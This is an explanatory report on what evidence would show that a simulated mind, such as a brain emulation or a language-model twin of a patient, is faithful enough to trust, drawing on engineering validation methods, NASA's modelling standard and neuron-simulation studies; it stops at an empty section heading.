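# What evidence should establish that a simulated mind is faithful enough to trust

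## What a simulated mind is and what relying on one involves

A simulated mind is a computer model intended to think or choose as a particular brain or person does. Some researchers map the cells and connections of a brain and try to run the map as a program. Others train a program on what a person has said, written and chosen. In both cases, the original is the brain or person that the model should match. The model's fidelity is how closely its measured behaviour and internal states match those of the original. A laboratory that wants to try out a drug on a simulated circuit can use a model that resembles brains in general. The model has to get much more right when people mean to act on its judgement in place of the original's.

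One example close to practical use comes from medicine. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues) proposes a program for patients who have lost the capacity to decide about their own treatment. Its developers would take a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, and train it further on the messages and records the patient has left on computers. Marchegiani (2026) describes the result as a simulation of the choices the patient would probably make. Older proposals relied on demographic correlations, which give the same answer for everyone of a similar background.

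Suppose a seventy-year-old woman has had a severe stroke, cannot communicate, and left no instructions. Her doctors can insert a feeding tube, but her children disagree about whether she would want one. A model trained on twenty years of her emails predicts that she would not. Before relying on that prediction, the doctors would want to know how often the model had matched her own choices on questions it had never seen, and whether any of those questions concerned illness. They would also want to know whether she herself would have given the same answer if asked twice, a few months apart, and how well her children can predict her wishes. Even in research settings, when it is unclear which treatment is clinically indicated, relatives identify the patient's wish only slightly more often than chance would, so a model could be more accurate than they are and still be wrong too often to trust.

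Nobody can check the model's answer against hers afterwards, so all the evidence has to come from before the stroke or from other people. Evidence collected early can be hard to interpret. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), fifteen participants trained an AI agent to make care decisions for them across five scenarios, and some edited their stated preferences between scenarios. Some edits reflected a change of view and others were attempts to steer the agent, so it is unclear what the agent should have learned. In October 2025, experts told Ars Technica that no hospital had deployed such a surrogate, though one researcher was taking the first steps towards a pilot in the United States.

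### Simulation, emulation and digital twin

The predictor learns from the woman's words and has no information about her brain, so it falls under simulation rather than emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew this distinction in *Whole Brain Emulation*, their roadmap for the field, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) adopted it in their survey, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. A *simulation* matches the original's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the internal processes behind them. An *emulation* matches the outputs by reproducing those internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail.

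Sandberg and Bostrom also give the distinction a mathematical form. Let the original have a state x that changes by a rule f under inputs I, and let it produce outputs O by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

The model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the original if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the original if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

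Brains would probably fail this definition if it were applied strictly. In a chaotic system, small differences between two starting states grow until the courses that follow have nothing in common, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can behave chaotically. They suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model then follows a course that the original could have taken, though perhaps not the one it did take. A faithful copy of a person may therefore sometimes give a different answer from the person, so a single mismatch is only weak evidence that the copy is unfaithful.

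Zanichelli and colleagues show why the distinction matters by imagining a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and stated views. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. The diary holds far less information than is needed to specify the writer's brain, so they expect the model to fail in novel situations. This argument is strong for memories, since training cannot recover a fact that the text does not contain. It is weaker for judgements, because a person's opinions are somewhat consistent and a close reader of a diary can often guess the next one, though how often a language model guesses correctly needs to be measured.

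A *digital twin* is a model of one particular system, brain or person, built from data about it. A twin of a person could be either an emulation built from a brain scan or a simulation built from emails. A *language-model twin* is a simulation made by giving a language model one person's interviews, survey answers or writings.

Zanichelli and colleagues also define the minimum requirements for an emulation, which they call a *minimal brain emulation*. They use seven scales: accuracy of the connections, share of the neurons included, variety of cell types, plasticity (the capacity of connections to change), realism of the individual neurons, neuromodulation and resolution in time. The emulation end of these scales requires a complete and accurate connectome (a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses between them), connections that grow and disappear as the brain changes, and several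 interacting systems of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that alter how circuits respond. A model must include at least 90% of the neurons to be called "whole brain".

A model can meet this minimum and still be a poor copy. Zanichelli and colleagues state that meeting it makes a model only a candidate, and they define faithfulness separately, as how well the model's predictions match measurements of the biological original. An emulation built from a blurred scan of the stroke patient's brain would have the right kind of machinery but might make choices she wouldn't, while the model trained on her emails, which has none of that machinery, might choose as she would nine times in ten. Her doctors therefore can't decide which model to believe just by knowing which one counts as an emulation.

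### Levels of success

Sandberg and Bostrom ranked the possible achievements in this field by level. The lowest levels are collections of data, and the highest concern consciousness and identity.

| Level | Name | What success means |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution three-dimensional scan of a whole brain |
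| 2 | Brain database | A database that joins the scan to the parts list |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | The model produces a substantial range of basic brain activity typical of the species, such as deep sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The model shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | The model's activity is characteristic of one brain and resembles that brain more than any other; most of its memories and skills survive |
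| 6a | Social role-fit or person emulation | The model can fill a social role, such as a job; in the limiting case, outsiders who know the person cannot tell the two apart |
| 6b | Mind emulation | The model has subjective experience of the same kind as the original |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | The model is a continuation of the original person |

Relying on an emulation for a particular person's judgement requires level 5. A level 4 model would reason and learn like a human, but not like any particular one, so it would tell the doctors little that they couldn't learn by asking other people. Level 5 requires only that the model resemble the patient more than it resembles anyone else, and such a model can still give the wrong answer about the feeding tube. Level 6a relies on outsiders to judge the model, and they may miss an error because they do not know what she would have chosen.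 So the doctors need a level 5 emulation and a measured match between its choices and hers on questions like the one they face.

A language-model twin is meant to reach level 6a without going through levels 1 to 5. The roadmap leaves open whether that is possible. Sandberg and Bostrom say it is not obvious how the sublevels of level 6 relate to each other, or how far success at levels 4 and 5 would bring them about. Such a twin has no brain activity to compare with the patient's, so the only evidence that it is faithful is the measured match between its choices and the patient's.

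Researchers can test whether a model's judgements match the original's without settling whether the model is conscious or is the same person. Sandberg and Bostrom see no strong metaphysical assumptions in any level up to 6a. But Koene's *From Structure to Self* (2025) argues that philosophy of mind shapes the tests when the aim is to preserve a patient's sense of self in an artificial brain.

### The vocabulary of testing

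Engineers have a settled vocabulary for checking models, which a simple example can introduce. A program might order lunch for an office worker, Ana, when she is stuck in meetings. It gives each dish on the canteen menu points for price, spiciness and whether she ate it the day before, then orders the dish with the most points.

The *intended use* is the specific decision people will rely on the output to make, here choosing Ana's weekday lunch from this canteen. If the program is wrong, Ana gets a dull meal. If she had a serious nut allergy, people would need far better evidence before relying on the same program with the same record.

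*Verification* means checking that the computer solves the model's equations correctly, which here means adding up the points as the formula prescribes. A program can pass this check and still order food she hates.

*Calibration* means adjusting the model's parameters to fit data. The programmer changes the points until the program reproduces what Ana ordered from January to March. The program's agreement with those orders then shows very little, because the programmer tuned the program to produce them.

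A *held-out test* uses data that was not used to build or adjust the model. The programmer sets aside Ana's April orders, finishes the program, and only then compares its output with those orders.

*Validation* means comparing the model's predictions with measurements of the real system, for a stated use. The April comparison is validation for canteen lunches. The range of conditions tested is the *domain of validation*, which here is the menus the canteen served that month, so a wedding buffet falls outside it.

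*Self-agreement* is how often the original gives the same response when tested twice. If Ana sees the same menu a month apart and picks the same dish 70% of the time, a program that matches her 65% of the time is doing well, because its score should be compared with 70% rather than 100%. But a program can exceed the original's self-agreement by leaving out the variety in the original's choices. Suppose Ana has two dishes to choose from and chooses soup at random 80% of the time. Two of her own choices then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a program that orders soup every day agrees with her 80% of the time.

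All of these depend on what the model is for. According to *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026), the principle behind existing certification is that assessors ask whether a simulator is faithful enough for a declared use, not whether it is as realistic as possible. The predictor at the stroke patient's bedside might be good enough to help her children start a conversation but far from good enough to decide for them.

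### Where the technology stands in late 2026

Complete connectomes exist for a few small animals. Researchers have produced roughly ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and have also mapped the brain of the fruit-fly larva. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons. On 3 September 2026 an international group published a single connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. It has 166,700 neurons, is the largest whole-brain connectome to date, and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour to reconstruct, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026).

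Sources disagree on whether the zebrafish larva's connectome is complete. *Carboncopies Connect* (2025), the newsletter of the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, describes it as complete. Zanichelli and colleagues, writing in September 2025, describe whole-brain images that were still being reconstructed and proofread, and a year later Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* refers to work on fish as ongoing. In mammals, only fragments of the brain have been reconstructed. The largest dense reconstruction in the mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The human counterpart is a piece of temporal cortex of about the same size, less than a millionth of the brain. By the time of the 2025 survey, people had fully proofread 104 of its some 16,000 identified cells.

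A connectome maps a brain's wiring, but a working model needs more than that. The Carboncopies Foundation stated in December 2025 that there was no validated working model of any brain, not even one with a few hundred neurons. The foundation has an interest in saying so, because it is launching a competition to change that, but newer work does not overturn its claim. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned a female fly's wiring into a network of 172,433 units and kept an earlier brain model's published settings without tuning them. They set the criteria for success in advance, then stimulated 15 pathways whose role in the animal is known. Seven pathways met every criterion. Several of the others fell short because the wiring diagram omits things such as an electrical connection between two neurons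 or the background activity of a living brain. The simulated fly that the company Eon Systems showed in March 2026 walks and grooms but cannot form memories, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026).

Specialists disagree about what is holding the field back. The Carboncopies Foundation holds that the main obstacle is now building and validating models rather than collecting data. *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field lacks data from tissue in which someone has recorded both the molecular structure of the synapses and how they respond to controlled disturbances. Without such data, the paper argues, researchers usually cannot infer a synapse's strength from its image, and many different settings of a model will reproduce the same recorded activity. The two positions overlap, because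 validating a model would also require measured responses to disturbances.

No existing model of a human brain qualifies as an emulation at any level of the roadmap. On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to build what it calls a digital twin of the human brain. The team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about both the project's usefulness and its feasibility. One of its main instruments is functional MRI, which tracks blood flow and oxygen. Zanichelli and colleagues judge it too coarse for emulation because it cannot resolve single neurons. The Stanford model would be a simulation in their sense, and because it would be trained on data from roughly 100 people, it need not be a twin of any one of them.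 *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) places a connectome-based twin of a primate at a ten-year horizon. The simulated minds of particular people that anyone can question today are language-model twins.

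## How engineers test whether a simulation can be relied on

Engineers often rely on simulations of events they can't stage. *Verification and Validation Benchmarks* (Oberkampf and Trucano, 2007) gives as examples the catastrophic failure of a full-scale containment building at a nuclear power plant, the long-term underground storage of nuclear waste, and a transport accident involving a nuclear weapon. The stroke patient's doctors have a similar problem, because they can't ask her the question they want the model to answer. Engineers test what they can, usually parts of the system and milder conditions, then estimate how large the error could be in the case they care about.

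### The validation hierarchy

*Verification, Validation, and Predictive Capability in Computational Engineering and Physics* (Oberkampf, Trucano and Hirsch, 2003) explains the approach with the example of a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound. The air heats the missile's skin so severely that it needs a coating that wears away and carries heat off with it, a process called ablation. To test whether a simulation can predict if the metal under the coating will stay cool enough, engineers break the missile down into tiers, each physically simpler than the one above, and compare the simulation with experiments at every tier where they can run them. This arrangement is called the *validation hierarchy*.

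The lowest tier consists of single-effect tests, or unit problems. Engineers might measure smooth hypersonic airflow over a plain cone in a wind tunnel, then turbulent flow. In another test, they blow gas out through the cone's wall to imitate vapour leaving a coating, without the complications of a real coating. They also measure how heat moves through a material that conducts better in one direction than in another. They can control these experiments closely and measure nearly everything. A pass supports the equations for that one process, over the speeds and temperatures tested, but doesn't show what happens when processes interact.

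Benchmark cases test several processes together. Engineers make hardware solely for these tests, such as a coated test piece, and expose it to hypersonic flow until the coating ablates. The vapour alters the airflow, which alters the heating, which in turn alters how fast the coating vaporises. If the simulation still matches the measurements, the engineers can infer that it handles this interaction for this shape and this range of conditions.

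At the subsystem tier, engineers test working hardware, in this case the missile's complete thermal protection. A pass shows that the simulation works for the real materials and joints as well as for idealised test pieces. It doesn't show how the protection will behave when the missile's structure bends under load.

The complete system is the missile in flight. Agreement between the simulation and the flights is the most direct evidence for the intended use, but only for the flights that took place. Engineers also learn little from it about why the simulation was right, because two errors may have cancelled out. When the simulation disagrees with a flight, they may be unable to tell which of its many parts is at fault.

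Good data become scarce towards the top of the validation hierarchy. Oberkampf and colleagues consider a true validation experiment on a complete complex system extremely difficult, if not impossible, and one on a subsystem feasible but expensive. Test conditions are also harder to control. In a flight test, engineers can't control the weather, and they often lack measurements of quantities that the simulation needs as inputs. They have to estimate those inputs, so a mismatch between simulation and test could come from a bad estimate rather than a bad model. Shaw, Luckring and colleagues, in *Exploitation of a Validation Hierarchy for Modeling and Simulation*, add that a complete system has too many possible combinations of operating conditions to test them all.

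The hierarchy therefore relies on the inference that a model with accurate parts is accurate as a whole. Oberkampf and colleagues admit that this rests on "linear-system thinking", and that the approach is weaker when processes in different tiers interact strongly. Shaw and colleagues warn that such interactions can produce behaviour that appears only in a narrow range of conditions, so tests can easily miss it. They also report that, in structures assembled from many components, engineers commonly underestimate *model-form uncertainty*, the error that comes from a model's assumptions.

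Some systems can't be separated into parts and tested one at a time. Romero (2007), in *A Paradigm of Model Validation and Validated Models for Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty Predictions*, gives the example of a pool of burning fuel. Experimenters can't start with combustion alone, then add turbulence, then soot, then radiated heat, because a fire has all of them at once. How much anyone can learn from tests of a brain's cells and wiring depends partly on whether the brain is more like a missile, which can be tested in parts, or more like a fire.

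Even where the parts can be separated, it is hard to decide how accurate each one has to be. Romero imagines engineers who will accept a 10% error in the predicted temperature of components inside a weapon engulfed by fire. They might allot 8% to the model of the fire and 2% to the model of heat flow inside the weapon. The 2% might then allow an 18% error in the model of the insulating foam and a 30% error in the model of heat passing between touching surfaces, or 20% and 10%, or many other pairs. Because the accuracy required of the whole doesn't determine a unique requirement for each part, Romero recommends judging accuracy at the top level, even though the data are worst there.

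The paperwork is also a burden. In *Validation Hierarchy and Building a Credibility Case Using Validation Suites*, Budzien, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, writes that the hierarchy works well as an organising principle, but that its details quickly become overwhelming in any nontrivial problem. She responds by automating the work with a set of reusable tests that engineers can run again whenever they replace, say, one model of copper with another.

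### Blind experiments

Most experiments aim to discover something or to prove a piece of hardware. A validation experiment aims to measure how well a model predicts. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked out six guidelines for such experiments during a wind-tunnel programme. Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, give them in substance as follows:

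1. Experimenters and modellers design the experiment together, and the modellers run the simulation beforehand to help plan it.
2. The experiment captures the relevant physics, and the experimenters measure every starting condition, boundary condition and other input that the simulation requires.
3. Both groups look for ways in which computation and measurement can strengthen each other.
4. The comparison is blind: the experimenters hand over all the inputs but withhold the measured results.
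5. The experimenters measure quantities at several levels, from totals for the whole object down to values at particular points.
6. They estimate the random and systematic errors in the results and in the inputs.

The first and fourth guidelines are compatible because the two groups collaborate on what to measure and then work separately until the predictions are fixed. Otherwise, a modeller who has seen the results can, in good faith, keep adjusting the settings until the simulation matches them, which turns the test into calibration. Oberkampf and colleagues value accurate prediction far above agreement reached after the results are known.

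Engineers also require the measurements to be independent. In some shock-wave experiments, researchers don't measure the material's temperature directly but use a simulation to calculate it from density and pressure. That may be acceptable for exploration, but the calculated temperature can't be used as evidence that a simulation gets temperatures right.

In Oberkampf and Trucano's experience, when a model fails a comparison with experiment, analysts commonly adjust its parameters until it agrees, change its assumptions, or blame the experimenters. The two researchers consider adjusting the parameters, known as calibration, sensible if the model will be used only for predictions about conditions very close to those already tested. But calibration rarely repairs the underlying weakness, because many approximations could have caused the disagreement, and adjusting one can hide an error in another.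 A recalibrated model needs a new blind test.

The fifth guideline guards against agreement by coincidence. A simulation could predict exactly the total heat entering the missile while making the nose too hot and the tail too cool. Engineers would need temperature sensors at many points to discover this. Romero makes the same argument about fires. Even if the predicted heating of a few objects matches the measurements, the details of the flames may be wrong, and each additional sensor in a different place makes a coincidence easier to catch. Likewise, a language-model twin that reproduces someone's average questionnaire score but gets the individual answers wrong has passed only the global test.

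### Measuring the mismatch

Repeated experiments give slightly different results, and a good simulation of them should vary too, so engineers need a way to compare two spreads of numbers. One that they use is the *area validation metric*. It starts from the cumulative distribution, a curve that gives, for each value x, the share of results at or below x. Let F(x) be this curve for the simulation's predictions and Sₙ(x) the curve for n measurements. The metric is the total area between them:

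d(F, Sₙ) = ∫ |F(x) − Sₙ(x)| dx

Suppose four runs of the missile simulation, with slightly different inputs, predict metal temperatures of 400, 410, 420 and 430°C, and four experiments give 380, 410, 420 and 450°C. Between 380 and 400°C, the measured curve is at one quarter and the predicted curve is at zero, which contributes 20 × 0.25 = 5°C of area. The curves coincide from 400 to 430°C. Between 430 and 450°C, the predicted curve is at 1 and the measured curve is at three quarters, which contributes another 5°C. The mismatch d is therefore 10°C. Comparing averages would show no error, because both sets average 415°C, even though the metal in one experiment got 20°C hotter than the highest prediction.

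*Validation of imprecise probability models* (Ferson, Oberkampf and Ginzburg) lists three advantages of the metric. It is expressed in the units of the quantity measured, so an engineer can compare a result of 10°C with the margin before the metal weakens. Anyone who starts from the same predictions and data gets the same answer. When the prediction and the data are both single numbers, the metric reduces to the ordinary difference between them.

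The metric works with a single measurement, but the result then needs careful interpretation. In one example, the predictions centre on 2, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the only observation is 4. The area is 2, the difference between the observation and the centre of the predictions. If the observation were exactly 2, the area would still be about 0.16, because one observation can't reproduce a spread of predictions. A small mismatch can therefore reflect a shortage of data rather than a fault in the model.

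A more serious limitation is that matching a person's overall distribution of choices is weak evidence about any one choice. Ferson and colleagues describe a weather model that gets the year's distribution of daily temperatures exactly right but has the seasons reversed. The area between the predicted and observed distributions is zero, yet the forecast for any particular day is useless. The program that orders lunch for Ana could fail in the same way by ordering soup 80% of the time, as she does, but on the wrong days. Researchers therefore also need to compare the answers question by question.

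### Variation and ignorance

Two kinds of uncertainty can cause a spread of results. Some quantities vary, such as the air temperature from one flight to the next, and further study won't change that. Engineers call this *aleatory* uncertainty and describe it with a probability distribution. Other quantities have a definite value that nobody knows, such as how well an untested coating conducts heat. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which further measurement can reduce. Roy and Oberkampf recommend describing a purely epistemic uncertainty by an interval alone, without claiming that values in the middle are more likely than those at the ends.

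When a simulation has uncertainty from both natural variation, such as the weather, and incomplete knowledge, such as a coating's exact conductivity, engineers keep the two separate. The analyst picks one possible value for the conductivity and runs the simulation over the whole range of weather to get one cumulative curve for the metal's temperature, then repeats this with other conductivities. The outer edges of all these curves form a *probability box*. If the box is wide, the engineers know that a laboratory test of the coating would help. If they had combined everything into a single curve, they couldn't have told whether to buy a test or a thicker coating.

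The distinction also applies to people. Ana chooses soup on four days out of five, which is variation. If she has never seen lentils on the menu, the programmer's uncertainty about whether she likes them is ignorance, and asking her would remove it. Model-form uncertainty is also ignorance, since better models and more experiments can reduce it.

### Estimating the error beyond the tests

Roy and Oberkampf work through a case in which the intended use lies outside the tested range. The object is a nozzle, the part of an engine through which hot gas leaves and produces thrust. The experiments are hypothetical, but the calculation is the one an engineer would do with real ones. At five gas pressures the area metric between simulated and measured thrust comes to:

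| Pressure (MPa) | Mismatch d (N) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 23.0 |
| 1.5 | 25.0 |
| 2.0 | 24.0 |
| 2.5 | 26.2 |
| 3.0 | 28.8 |

The engineers want to use the simulation at 6 MPa, where they have no measurements. They first fit a straight line to the five mismatches, with p for the pressure:

d̂ = 20.28 + 2.56p

At 6 MPa the line gives 35.6 N. The five values don't lie exactly on the line, however, so a new measurement probably wouldn't either. The engineers add a margin P, the half-width of a 95% prediction interval, which the standard formula for a straight-line fit supplies:

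P = t · s · √(1 + 1/n + (p − p̄)² / Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²)

Here s is the typical scatter of the values about the line, 1.11 N, and t is 3.18, a multiplier that is large because there are only five of them. The last term under the root grows with the distance between the target p and p̄, the average tested pressure of 2 MPa. At 3 MPa, the edge of the tested range, P would be about 4.5 N. At 6 MPa it is 9.7 N. The estimated model-form uncertainty is then

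U = max(d̂, 0) + P = 35.6 + 9.7 = 45.3 N

This is more than 50% larger than the worst mismatch anyone measured, but less than 2% of the predicted thrust. Roy and Oberkampf add 36.8 N for the numerical error estimated during verification, and widen the predicted distribution by the total on both sides. If the nozzle must deliver at least 2,600 N, the probability of failure is then between 0 and 0.22, a range that reflects how much the engineers know.

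The method assumes that the error keeps following a straight line for another 3 MPa, farther than the whole 2 MPa span of the tests, and that the scatter about the line stays the same. The 95% covers only the scatter, and only if the line is right. A curve with a squared term, fitted to the same five values, differs from the line by less than 1 N anywhere in the tested range. But at 6 MPa the curve gives 55.1 N before any margin is added, well above the 45.3 N that was meant to be the cautious figure.

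The method fails completely if a new physical effect appears between 3 and 6 MPa. Romero describes how an object placed in a fire creates swirling flow along its surface, which is absent when the fire burns alone. A model tested on a fire without the object may get the mixing of fuel and air wrong, and therefore the heating too. Romero therefore insists that a model is validated only for the conditions tested, and would call a prediction for other conditions a best estimate with an uncertainty attached.

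A comparison from Virginia Tech gives this kind of method qualified support. *Assessment of Model Validation, Calibration, and Prediction Approaches* (2019) tested four techniques on a simple model of an aircraft wing section, using a more detailed simulation in place of reality so that the true error was known. A modified area metric generally did best when data were sparse or the extrapolation was large. Bayesian calibration, which adjusts a correction term to fit the data, did better when there were plenty of data covering the conditions of use. Because a simulation stood in for reality, the comparison didn't include the kind of surprises that worry Romero.

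### What NASA requires

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) turns much of this into rules. The agency began work on it after a 2004 review that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. The current version has 43 requirements, most of which involve keeping a record.

The people responsible for a model must record its intended use and its acceptance criteria, including what will count as successful validation. When development ends, they record the *permissible uses*, the purposes for which NASA formally allows the model. They must also validate the model and record the domain of validation. Anyone who uses it outside that domain, or for another purpose, must attach a warning to the results that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and what the consequences may be. For the nozzle, the user would have to warn that the tests stopped at 3 MPa and the prediction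 was for 6 MPa. Reports to decision-makers must include an uncertainty estimate or a clear statement that none is available.

How much testing a simulation needs depends on the stakes. NASA suggests scoring how serious a wrong decision would be and how much the model influences the decision. Influence is highest, or "controlling", when the model is the only information available. A controlling model should clearly comply in full with NASA's standard once the possible consequences reach the middle of the scale, which for people means a minor injury. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers has adapted several of NASA's concepts for models of medical devices.

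NASA grades the validation evidence from 0 to 4. The right-hand column of this table applies the levels to the missile's heat shield.

| Level | Evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | A simulation with no documented tests |
| 1 | The problem is clear and the model's design addresses it | Experts agree that the equations include the relevant physics |
| 2 | Agreement with a similar system, for at least some important quantities | Measurements from an older missile with a related coating |
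| 3 | Agreement with the real system in a representative environment, for all important quantities, across much of its operating range | The actual missile in a wind tunnel at many speeds |
| 4 | Agreement with the real system in its operating environment, for all quantities, across the entire operating range | Instrumented flights at every combination of speed and height it will meet |

Levels 2 to 4 also allow comparison with a more detailed model that has itself reached the same level. A model must meet every condition of a level to reach it. NASA sets no minimum level. Each project chooses its own threshold and must determine and report the level its model reaches, so a poor model can comply fully with the requirements as long as its users know that it is poor.

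In the handbook that accompanies the standard, NASA (2026) gives advice on AI models for the first time. When an AI model predicts how a real system will respond, its developers should meet the same expectations as other modellers. They should document where the training data came from, explain their choices in building and training the model, and test it on data independent of the training data. NASA asks for evidence that the data include abnormal conditions as well as normal ones, that someone has looked for coincidental patterns in them, and that they aren't so clean that the model will fail on noisy real-world inputs. It also concedes that outsiders often can't inspect a commercial model or its training data, which may make evaluation difficult or impossible.

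The handbook treats chatbots mainly as office tools, to which the standard applies less. A language-model twin uses the same technology, but people would use it to predict what a real person will choose, so the stricter advice fits it better. In that advice, NASA asks for enough training data to fit every parameter to the confidence the use requires. This would be very hard to satisfy, because large language models have billions of parameters and twenty years of one woman's emails can't determine them. Such a model has learned mostly from other people's writing, so its developers would have to show by testing that its answers reflect her views rather than other people's.

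### How a mind differs from a missile

Engineers can usually assume that the system they tested is the one they will use. NASA makes developers record *obsolescence criteria*, the changes to the real system that would invalidate the model. This works for hardware because someone knows when a part has been replaced, but a person learns, falls ill and changes her mind without keeping a record. Testing can also change her, because answering a difficult question about feeding tubes makes her think about them. When researchers ask again a month later to measure how consistent her answers are, she may have reconsidered or may simply remember what she said. Validation results for a simulated person therefore need a date, and they lose value over time at a rate that no maintenance schedule can show.

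A harder problem is that her life is open-ended. Engineers define a domain of validation by listing the inputs and measuring how far apart two conditions are. The nozzle has one input, and 6 MPa is 3 MPa beyond the last test. No comparable scale measures the distance between declining a blood-pressure pill and declining a feeding tube. Without one, nobody can fit a line to the errors or calculate a prediction interval, so when to apply the warning label is a matter of opinion. Researchers can partly address this by holding out a whole subject. For instance, they could build the model from records that never mention illness, then test it on medical choices. That would measure the error on one unfamiliar subject, but they would still have to assume that the next is no harder.

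NASA has long experience with one-of-a-kind systems. Its handbook contrasts them with commercial aircraft, whose makers can accumulate hours of test flights. Engineers can still test duplicates of a spacecraft's parts to destruction, but they have no duplicate of the patient. The nearest equivalent of level 2 would be to build models of other people by the same process and check those. Good results would support the process, but even a process that works for most people may have produced a bad model of the patient.

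With only one specimen, most important questions also get at most one answer. Ferson and colleagues offer a way to pool single observations. The analyst finds the percentile at which each one falls in the distribution the model predicted for it. If the predictions are right, the percentiles will spread evenly from 0 to 100. For yes-or-no answers, the equivalent check is whether she said yes to about 70% of the questions on which the model gave yes a 70% chance. But if she says yes to 60% of all questions, a model that gives yes a 60% chance on every question will also pass, and its prediction about the feeding tube would be of no use to her doctors.

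## Evidence from the parts: cells, wiring and numerical accuracy

Researchers can divide a brain into tiers, much as engineers divide a missile. The lowest tier is the ion channel, a pore through which charged atoms cross a neuron's membrane. The tiers above it are the neuron, the synapse, the local circuit, the brain region and the whole brain. Researchers can compare a model with living tissue at each tier. These tests apply only to emulations, not to language-model twins.

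| Level | What researchers can compare with a model | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Ion channel | The current through one type of channel in a single cell | The distribution of channels across a scanned brain |
| Neuron | The timing of its electrical pulses, called spikes, to the millisecond | Such recordings from more than a few thousand cells at once |
| Synapse | Its position and the two cells it joins | Precise strengths for whole populations of neurons |
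| Local circuit | The rhythms and firing patterns of its cells | Measurements of most of the chemical signals that alter them |
| Region | The activity of about a million neurons in mouse cortex | Individual spikes in many of those neurons |
| Whole brain | The activity of about half of a roundworm's neurons, or about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain | A recording of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal |

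Zanichelli and colleagues describe most of the limits on recording. *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, by Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), describes the gap at the synapse. Recordings of single neurons in humans are made only in clinical settings and cover tiny volumes, so nearly all the evidence about the parts of an emulation of the stroke patient would have to come from other people or animals.

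### Single neurons and numerical accuracy

To test a model neuron, researchers inject a current into a real neuron, apply the same current to the model and compare the spikes. Models can do well on this test. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* describes a 1991 chip that responded to a current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the neocortex. However, a network built from accurate model neurons may still be inaccurate.

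Pauli, Weidel and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducing Polychronization*, reran a model by Izhikevich in which 1,000 simulated neurons form *polychronous groups*, sets of neurons that fire in a repeatable sequence. The original program advanced in steps of 1 millisecond, ten times longer than usual. The team wrote a "locked" version, which calculated voltages every 0.1 milliseconds but let neurons fire only at whole milliseconds, and a high-resolution version, which used 0.1-millisecond steps throughout. Under a steady current, a single neuron fired 7.10 times a second in the locked version and 7.13 times in the high-resolution one. Average firing rates in the full networks were also close, at 2.73 and 2.84 spikes a second. But the locked network contained about 13,000 groups, while the high-resolution network contained 151.

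Artificial synchrony caused the difference. Suppose two spikes are due to reach a neuron at 5.2 and 5.8 milliseconds. A program that handles spikes only at whole milliseconds delivers both at 6, and in this network two strong spikes arriving together are enough to make a neuron fire. That neuron's spike also falls on a whole millisecond, so it is likely to coincide with others. The model's learning rule then strengthens connections whose sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, which helps preserve the accidental pattern.

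The original program also calculated its neurons' voltages coarsely. They often reached about 1,000 millivolts, although the neurons are supposed to fire and reset at 30. The program produced a rhythm of about 40 cycles a second, which dropped to about 25 when Pauli and colleagues calculated the voltages more finely.

Finding errors of this kind is part of verification, and modellers can do it by rerunning the program with a shorter time step. According to *Phenomenological modeling of diverse and heterogeneous synaptic dynamics at natural density* (2022), the artificial synchrony disappears as the step shrinks towards zero. Shorter steps slow the simulation, so storing each spike's exact time within the step is a faster remedy. Precise simulators also produce similar results. In *Limits to high-speed simulations of spiking neural networks using general-purpose computers*, the intervals between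 spikes differed no more between two precise simulators than between samples from either one, while two less precise simulators differed more.

Two programs can agree with each other and still not match a brain. In *Rigorous Neural Network Simulations*, Trensch, Gutzen and colleagues (2018) propose calling a comparison between programs *substantiation*, to distinguish it from validation. They moved Izhikevich's network to brain-inspired hardware and found that even small deviations in single neurons affected the network's behaviour.

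A wrong learning rule can be harder to find than a time step that is too coarse. Pauli and colleagues replaced the model's learning rule with one that has the same effect on a synapse when each of its two neurons fires once, and differs only in how it counts several spikes close together. The network then formed at most 11 groups, where the original had formed thousands. A laboratory that tested synapses only with single pairs of spikes would have accepted both rules.

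### Errors in the wiring

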